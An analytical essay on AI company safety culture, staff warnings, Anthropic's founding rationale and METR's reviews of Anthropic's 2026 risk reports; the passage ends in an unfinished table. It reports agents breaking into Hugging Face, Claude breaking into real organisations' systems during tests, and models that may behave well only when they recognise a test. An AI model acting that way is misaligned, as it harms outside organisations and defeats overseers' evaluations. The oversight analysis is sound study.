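Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct proof that drift is under way in AI companies, writing that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the repeated changes to safety policies could instead mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. Engineers can measure erosion in an O-ring, but often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or noise. AI companies also talk about their risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough when the organisation's structure stays the same.

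A more serious problem is that they chose three cases that ended in disaster. They acknowledge that these cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. To know whether the four mechanisms predict disaster, we also need to know how common they are in organisations that never have one. Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of disaster, and 95% of organisations that go on to have a disaster show all four mechanisms. Finding all four would raise the organisation's chance of disaster to about 35% if 20% of safe organisations also show them, but only to about 12% if 80% do.

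Barkett and colleagues support their theory with a review of 33 studies that found evidence of these dynamics in every industry examined, including aviation and rail. But the review also suggests that the dynamics are common in industries where most organisations usually avoid disaster, which would make them a weaker warning than the three famous cases imply.

As a better test, they propose comparing changes in companies' safety policies with the events that preceded them. Policies should change after new safety findings if a company is learning, and loosen when competitors move ahead if it is drifting. OpenAI tightened its rules in August after an accident, which looks like learning, but NASA also tightened its procedures after Challenger and later undid many of the changes.

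The Hugging Face incident has the same selection problem, because it drew attention by ending in a break-in. A list of the 80 or more times OpenAI lost control of its agents would be more informative, especially if it recorded who noticed each one, whether they stopped the test and what happened next. Researchers could then compare the warnings OpenAI handled well with those it missed. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or review the worst. California says OpenAI has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

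## AI company staff who believe their work may cause extinction and continue

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. OpenAI's on-call staff had failed to understand what the agents' message board meant, but the employees who signed the letter did see a danger in their own industry. In September, some researchers at Anthropic wrote that the technology they were building might kill everyone, and the AI companies continued to build it after both warnings.

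### What the July letter asked for

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They warned that if AI systems could build better AI systems, progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. Because every company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone together.

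This was a modest request, as the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet and did not mention extinction. Signing also carried little risk for most employees, because senior people had signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter is good evidence that worry about losing control of AI has spread well beyond the companies' safety teams, but it is little evidence of how bad the signatories expect the outcome to be.

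Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for AI systems with the wrong goals, worried that safety work might not keep pace with new models. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best released model.

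### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on the initial training of AI models, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

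*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the researchers were under, though he did not call it fake. He wrote that the researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

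Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views, against 169 million for Coxon's first post. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog, attributes the difference to the replies, because people still employed at the companies confirmed what Coxon had written. (Coxon had also arranged newspaper coverage in advance, but that has no bearing on whether his colleagues were right to agree.)

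Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to find one.

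Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

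Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He had spent more than two years at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic, but his description of Anthropic has more support because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it. The contrast can only be true on average, since OpenAI employs Gao and Carroll, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the resignation by calling for "extreme caution".

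### How much the estimate is worth

By September, many staff had recognised the hazard and some had estimated its size. Their estimates are enormous by the standards of other dangerous projects. A 10% chance of killing everyone is about 33,000 times the three-in-a-million threshold at which Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped the atomic bomb project. The biologists who renounced mirror life did not need a probability anywhere near 10% to justify stopping.

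But a sincere estimate can still be wrong. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has derived it from something like the event trees that Rasmussen's team used for reactors. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, makes this distinction about Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and defends him against false claims about his career, but rejects the forecast that humanity might be gone within five years. Marcus also thinks that constant attention to the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does.

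Other critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. VandeHei and Allen reply that they talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Coxon wrote that senior people express their fears more freely in private than to the press. Amodei seemed to concede part of this when he said in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

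Hubinger's reply is also much more likely to be sincere than to be hype. A company about to sell shares might want investors to believe that its product could change the world, but it would hardly want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for controlling that product.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered Coxon in a CNN interview on 13 September and, according to paddo, agreed with him far more than he disagreed. A day earlier, he had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what large groups of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause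 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei had thought that the earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
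2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, and that nobody should start the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack". Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In September, the only step Anthropic took alone was to let outsiders watch, and it left slowing down to agreements that did not yet exist.

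paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is too harsh, since outside evaluators may find things that embarrass the company, and few chief executives ask for regulation of their own industry in such detail. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed legal limits on AI's role in improving itself, and wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the proposal voluntarily. But a reader who accepted Hubinger's 10% could reasonably ask why the company was still training more capable models at all.

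Hubinger's figure covers AI as a whole, including every other company, whereas Amodei's answer depends on Anthropic's own effect on the risk. If the risk is 10% with Anthropic and would be 12% without it, its staff are helping to save lives, however frightening 10% may be. If it would have been 8% without Anthropic, they are making things worse. Amodei writes that the company was founded in the belief that its existence could lower the overall risk. He therefore recognises the hazard and takes its size seriously, but denies that his own organisation adds to it on balance. Anthropic's staff and their critics disagree on this point, which is the third of the four steps from hazard to action.

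### The founding argument

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would put more weight on safety. The case for doing so, which Coxon summarised in his posts and Amodei has defended at greater length, runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whether or not careful people take part.
2. The outcome will be safer if a careful company is among the leaders.
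3. A company can stay among the leaders only by developing AI about as fast as its competitors.
4. Careful people should therefore join the race.

Amodei would object to the word "race" in the last line. He writes that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others", and that the aim is to set an example that others follow. Yet he also says that the strategy works much better for a company at the frontier, which brings back the third premise. After the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". (Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled this comment better.)

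### Whether AI would have been built anyway

The first premise is hard to dispute in 2026, when several American and Chinese companies are developing advanced models, but it was less obvious when the founders began. The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI was unusual in having the money, ideology and fundraising talent to gamble on very large language models, and that even Google held back until ChatGPT succeeded. Amodei had helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessors, so if Hao is right, some of the people who believed powerful AI was inevitable helped make it inevitable.

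Even if somebody was always going to build powerful AI, the date matters. Another strong competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic's presence has brought powerful AI forward by a year, its safety research has to make up for the loss of that year. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much Anthropic has sped things up, so even if somebody else would have built powerful AI anyway, that doesn't settle whether founding the company was a good idea.

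Coxon also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at the companies, and that this helped people justify continuing. An insider who needs a dangerous competitor to justify the work has a motive to overestimate the danger that competitor poses. NASA's managers had no such motive, because they had no rival shuttle programme to cite as a more dangerous alternative.

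### Whether the careful company is careful

The second premise requires Anthropic's leaders to judge their own virtue. If Hutmacher and colleagues are right about identity, the leaders should find this especially hard, because few questions matter more to the founders' identity than whether their company makes the world safer. The answer also depends on what the world would be like without Anthropic, which nobody can observe, so the evidence does little to limit wishful thinking.

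Anthropic's conduct is easier to examine. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, listed nine things about Anthropic that seemed to conflict with its warnings, and Amodei replied at length. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, sets out both arguments. He often criticises the company but also credits it with taking bold positions despite real harm to its own interests.

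Several of Calvin's items concern speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and was spending heavily on using AI to speed up its research, to the point where its model Claude led 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for a slowdown. Even if so, they show what staying at the frontier involves, and they add to the acceleration that he gave as his first reason for alarm.

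Anthropic's first explanation of a series of security incidents is a more direct example of self-serving judgement. During security tests in the summer, Claude broke into the computer systems of real organisations. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as a consequence of misconfigured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". This placed the fault in the tests rather than the product, much as early factory owners blamed injuries on the workers who used their machines. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei counts it among the things the company could have handled better.

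Amodei answered by listing choices that had lost Anthropic money or political support. The company had backed a California law on AI safety when regulation was unpopular, put very strict limits on what its models would do in biology, delayed the release of its model Mythos and clashed with the US Department of War. It had also supported controls on exports to China, refused to sell to companies based there and given 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

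The two lists are good evidence that Anthropic is sometimes willing to accept losses for safety. They cannot show that the world is safer with Anthropic in it, because a company can accept many small losses for safety while its largest effect is to speed up its competitors. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for the most capable systems makes that assertion harder to accept.

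### When every company reasons the same way

The founding argument is not specific to Anthropic, so any company that considers itself responsible can use it. Sam Altman used a version of it in 2015, before he and others founded OpenAI. In an email to Elon Musk that later came out in court, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI believing they could do better, and in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left to start a company called Safe Superintelligence. Each decision may have looked responsible to the people who made it, but together they created several competitors where there had been one feared leader, Google.

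An invented example shows how this can happen even when everyone is sincere. Suppose that only companies A and B can build a very powerful AI system, and that A considers itself the more careful. If neither hurries, they are equally likely to finish first, and A puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if A wins and 15% if B does. Each company that races adds two percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. A company that races alone has a 90% chance of finishing first. A's estimates of the overall risk are then:

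| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 10% | 16% |
| A races | 8% | 14% |

A thinks that racing lowers the risk by two percentage points, whatever B does. If B thinks equally well of itself, it reasons the same way. Both therefore race, and each believes the risk is 14%, although it would have been 10% if both had held back. Stanciuc describes this trap, in which everyone seems to believe in the danger but nobody believes they can stop alone.

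The trap depends on each company believing that it is safer than its rival. Racing raises A's chance of finishing first by 40 percentage points. If B is 10 points more dangerous than A, this improvement in A's chances removes 4 points of risk, which is more than the 2 points that racing adds. If B were less than 5 points more dangerous, racing would raise the risk, with A's other figures unchanged. A and B cannot both be right that the other is more dangerous, so at least one of them is racing because it overestimates its own relative safety, and neither can easily find out which.

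The signatories of the July letter asked for a way out of this trap. Their request makes sense for someone who accepts the founding argument, because a company that will not slow down alone may be glad to slow down with everyone else. It also lets outsiders test a company's sincerity, since a company that wants everyone to hold back should support rules that would bind it even when it is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit Anthropic well, which is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write the rules.

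### The race to the top

Amodei's main reply is that responsible practices spread from one company to others, which he calls a "race to the top". In recruitment, he says, many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, by his account. He thinks customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and that people underestimate these pressures because they are decentralised.

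There is some evidence that one company's safety policies can influence others. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which tied the safeguards it needed to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. They might have done so anyway, since governments were also pressing for such commitments, but Anthropic's example probably helped.

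The mechanism should work best for practices that attract staff and do not slow a company down much, such as publishing research or safety reports. It is less suited to spreading restraint, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier and much of the influence that was supposed to make others follow. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he looks to governments and joint agreements to bring about a slowdown. Competitors can also copy a company's decision to weaken its rules as easily as a decision to strengthen them.

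### The commitments Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its responsible scaling policy and abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. Amodei told Calvin that the company needed the flexibility.

The case for the change follows from the founding argument. If one careful company stops while the rest continue, the least careful developers gain ground, and the pause may do more harm than good. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit when a company no longer expects to keep it. More than 1,300 industry employees later agreed that companies were under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

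But such a commitment is useful because it settles the question beforehand. People who set a stopping point before they know whether they will reach it have less reason to choose a convenient one. Thiokol's managers had no firm temperature limit for the booster joints, and on the night before the Challenger launch they had to decide under pressure whether cold was dangerous. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Without a rule fixed in advance, the people with the most to lose from that conclusion would have to reach it when stopping meant giving up the most.

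Amodei's appeal to flexibility does not settle whether Anthropic was learning or drifting, as Barkett and colleagues use those words. But the timing is awkward for him because, seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to slow down alone if necessary, he announced that slowing down had become essential.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies and campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), its central charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change of policy. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark,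 who had helped correct the safety argument for particle colliders. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed.

The critics ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they probably did not all have the same objection. Someone who fears extinction may think Anthropic is too reckless, while someone who does not may dislike a company that preaches caution and builds quickly. The number of critics therefore shows how widely people distrust the company, but it is weak evidence that the company increases the risk of extinction.

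The statement is also compatible with much of what Anthropic's defenders believe. A company can be the most careful of those at the frontier and still not be safe. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, and Hubinger's description of his own employer is similar. The remaining disagreement is over whether the most careful competitor makes the AI race less dangerous or gives respectable people a reason to join it.

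### Shares and the stock offering

The day after the statement, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company held shares worth about $17.5 million.

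Employees with that much at stake have an obvious reason to conclude that the work should continue. Coxon gave up his stake. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, and that staff have to stay for six before their stock vests (becomes theirs to keep). He no longer had anything to gain by exaggerating Anthropic's power, so the accusation of hype is hard to sustain against him. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his post accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to increase their value.

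Senior staff usually have more equity, and Marks says they are also more worried about the risk. If money were the main thing distorting insiders' judgement, they should be the least worried. His remark is an impression, not a survey result, and senior staff may worry more because they see unreleased models or because the founders were worried from the start. Even so, it suggests that equity does not stop people from seeing the danger or believing it is large.

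Money could still bias employees who accept that AI may kill everyone. An Anthropic employee can admit this danger without losing money, provided they also believe that Anthropic makes it less likely. If they stop believing that, they have to consider leaving, and may have to give up unvested shares. Money is therefore most likely to bias their judgement of whether the company adds to the risk, which is also the question with the weakest evidence. This bias is harder for outsiders to detect than a greedy insider's denial of the hazard, because the employee's warnings are sincere.

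The stock offering may also change the pressure on the company itself. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh its mission against profit. But it now has public shareholders who paid a price based on expectations of enormous growth. Karpf notes that before the sale Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

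### Who joins and who stays

Selection removes the most worried people from Anthropic, but it also brings worried people in. Amodei says many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and some of them, including Leike, had left OpenAI over safety. The movement of worried people from OpenAI to Anthropic could produce the contrast Coxon noticed even if neither company influenced what its staff believe.

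Anthropic also selects for people who believe its founding argument. A researcher who fears extinction but rejects the argument has little reason to join, and someone who stops believing it has a strong reason to leave, as Coxon did. Suppose 1,000 researchers all think AI could kill everyone, and 300 of them accept the founding argument. If 100 of those 300 join the company but only 7 of the other 700 do, about 93% of those who join will accept the argument, compared with 30% of the original thousand.

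Agreement among Anthropic's staff that their work makes the world safer is therefore very weak evidence that it does. Their agreement about the danger is better evidence, though the company selects for that belief too. Statements from people who had a reason to believe otherwise are more informative. Pachocki's call for extreme caution carries some weight because he helps run a company whose staff, according to Coxon, have not taken in what is at stake.

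### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also affect what its staff say by deciding whom to keep. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), by the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

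The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

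Both accounts may be true. The researchers could have broken the rules on sharing information because they thought METR needed it to judge a danger. Companies have legitimate secrets, including model details that thieves or hostile governments would like to have, so OpenAI's explanation is not absurd. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, and it has an interest in calling this a matter of confidentiality, while the researchers have an equally clear interest in calling it a matter of safety. An outsider who doesn't know what the researchers told METR cannot say who is right.

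The dismissals may make staff more cautious in either case. It is safe to sign a letter alongside the chief scientist, or to post a high probability of extinction when the chief executive agrees with it. It takes more courage to give an outsider specific information that might lead to a delay, and three people who worked on safety at OpenAI have lost their jobs in a dispute over doing roughly that. Before the Challenger launch, NASA took the silence of Thiokol's engineers for agreement. An evaluator who hears few complaints from AI company staff will have to consider whether there is little to complain about or people have become afraid to talk.

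## Anthropic's assessments of its own risk and what outside reviewers found

METR, the evaluator in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, has also reviewed Anthropic's published assessments of the danger from its own models. It published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed each time that the risk was low but repeatedly found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. By the last review, it also thought Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own warning thresholds.

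### The pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a practice version of the risk reports that its responsible scaling policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated that risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger and another colleague reviewed the report internally. Hubinger later estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction, which is compatible with the report's rating because the report covered only models that already existed.

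In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers had read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, along with other internal material. But METR warned that its methods would not work if a developer were trying to game the review. METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the facts presented, but largely had to trust Anthropic about those facts.

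Anthropic published a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages withheld from the public. It also used its own tests of the model, including a measurement of how long a task the model could complete. Anthropic revised the report as a result of its exchange with METR and sent the new version on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and again accepted the overall conclusion.

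### What sixteen employees thought

Anthropic's first full risk report also appeared in February 2026. One section covered automated research and development, the risk that an AI system might make a catastrophe possible by doing all the research in some field by itself. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of its evidence was a survey of 16 employees who used the model. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, a technical document Anthropic released that month, none of them thought that better software and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

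In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey in the risk report revealed little about the overall level of risk. It listed several weaknesses:

- **Too few people.** Even if 16 employees were a random sample, a unanimous "no" would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff thinking "yes", because a sample of 16 would then miss every one of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16).
- **Coarse answers.** When people can answer only yes or no, someone who thinks the model does a tenth of a researcher's job looks the same as someone who thinks it does nine tenths. METR asked for more gradations.
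- **Framing.** The wording could influence the answers, and METR recommended changing it.
- **Poor calibration.** Earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in the survey of 16 as a "no". Excluding it would raise the upper limit only from 17% to 18%, so the mistake hardly affects the result. It is more worrying as a sign that nobody may have checked the evidence carefully, since it happened to favour the conclusion and readers could not have found it without the raw answers.

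The programmers in METR's experiment overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their answer that the model could not replace a researcher would be more reassuring than it looks. But they also had a reason to underestimate the model, because Anthropic might have to adopt costly safeguards if it had a model that could replace a researcher.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research, and that this might also lead to catastrophe. An employee who answers "no, it cannot replace a researcher" may still be working twice as fast because of the model.

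METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests had found the model incapable of research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those areas. Much of this evidence becomes available only after a release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. If a company uses a model only internally, there may never be any public reports about it.

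Anthropic planned changes to the report after seeing the criticism. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the planned changes, and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic continued to survey its staff. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research complained that readers of a later survey did not know what the question was or how long people had spent answering it. It suggested that Anthropic instead publish its own considered view, or that of a senior figure such as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, with precise definitions.

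### How the August report argues

Anthropic's second risk report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July. For each threat model, meaning a way the company's AI might cause a catastrophe, it sets out claims, the evidence for them and a final rating.

The section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, has the most elaborate argument. It mainly concerns two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one that Anthropic calls Model 2. In simplified form, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that:

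1. The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely. Four arguments support this, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
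5. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, safeguards would probably stop it. For the hidden, pervasive kind of misalignment, this is only "somewhat likely".
6. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong, and the risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

This resembles the event trees that Rasmussen's team drew for nuclear reactors. A catastrophe requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and each claim is that one of them is improbable. The last claim corresponds to the team's belief that they had not missed an important kind of accident.

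Unlike Rasmussen's team, which used numbers, Anthropic mostly states likelihoods in words. If "very unlikely" means 1% and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work fail 30% of the time, the chance that a model has hidden, pervasive misalignment and that safeguards fail to contain it is 0.3%. If the same words mean 5% and 40%, the chance is 2%, nearly seven times higher. Even a reader who accepts the whole argument can't tell which of these risks Anthropic has in mind.

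The claims may also fail together, as reactor safety systems did when one flood disabled them all. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could lead Anthropic to underestimate the model's ability to do harm unnoticed, miss its misalignment and overrate the safeguards. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is hard to treat as an independent check when Claude's trustworthiness is in question.

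### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It said the existing evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change therefore indicates that Anthropic is less confident, but without numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much the estimated risk rose.

A second rating changed because of a gap in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic uses automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not previously noticed the gap and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical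 and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

Anthropic wrote its February report during those eleven months, without knowing that a safeguard was partly off. Even a careful argument about how well the filters work would not have revealed that they were partly off. Anthropic failed at the first step of recognition, seeing the hazard, but it deserves some credit for publishing the failure.

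Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, after calling it very low for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. According to ai.rud.is, the company had become noticeably less sure of its case. Anthropic's best tests of its models' ability had become too easy to show whether the models were still improving.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's directors and sits outside its ordinary shareholder structure. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an external review of the company's risk report but had not done so, though METR did review two sections.

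### METR's October review

In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

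The outside reviewers agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training models to behave well. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that is safe because it is not very capable becomes less safe as it improves, and Anthropic is trying to improve its models as fast as its competitors do. The same reviewers could reach a different verdict on a model released a few months later, even if Anthropic's safety work had not got worse.

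Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A verdict of "low" is weak evidence if the methods would often give it even when the risk is high. Suppose they give that verdict 90% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who began with even odds would be only 56% confident that the risk was low after reading the report.

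### Had AI already doubled the speed of research?

Anthropic's policy sets a numerical threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which makes METR's dispute with Anthropic over automated research easier to follow. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version of the policy in force since July sets two conditions. Models must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources. This kind of threshold covers the possibility that METR had found missing from the February report.

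Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than twofold so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

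The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out a doubt. When a threshold is set at exactly 2, it matters a great deal whether the company thinks it is far below it or may already be over it. Exxon's public statements, by contrast, contradicted its scientists' findings, but in both cases outsiders had a less worrying picture than the people who had done the analysis.

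METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR released the results of a much larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

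The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests into one score. The estimates vary with how METR uses it:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
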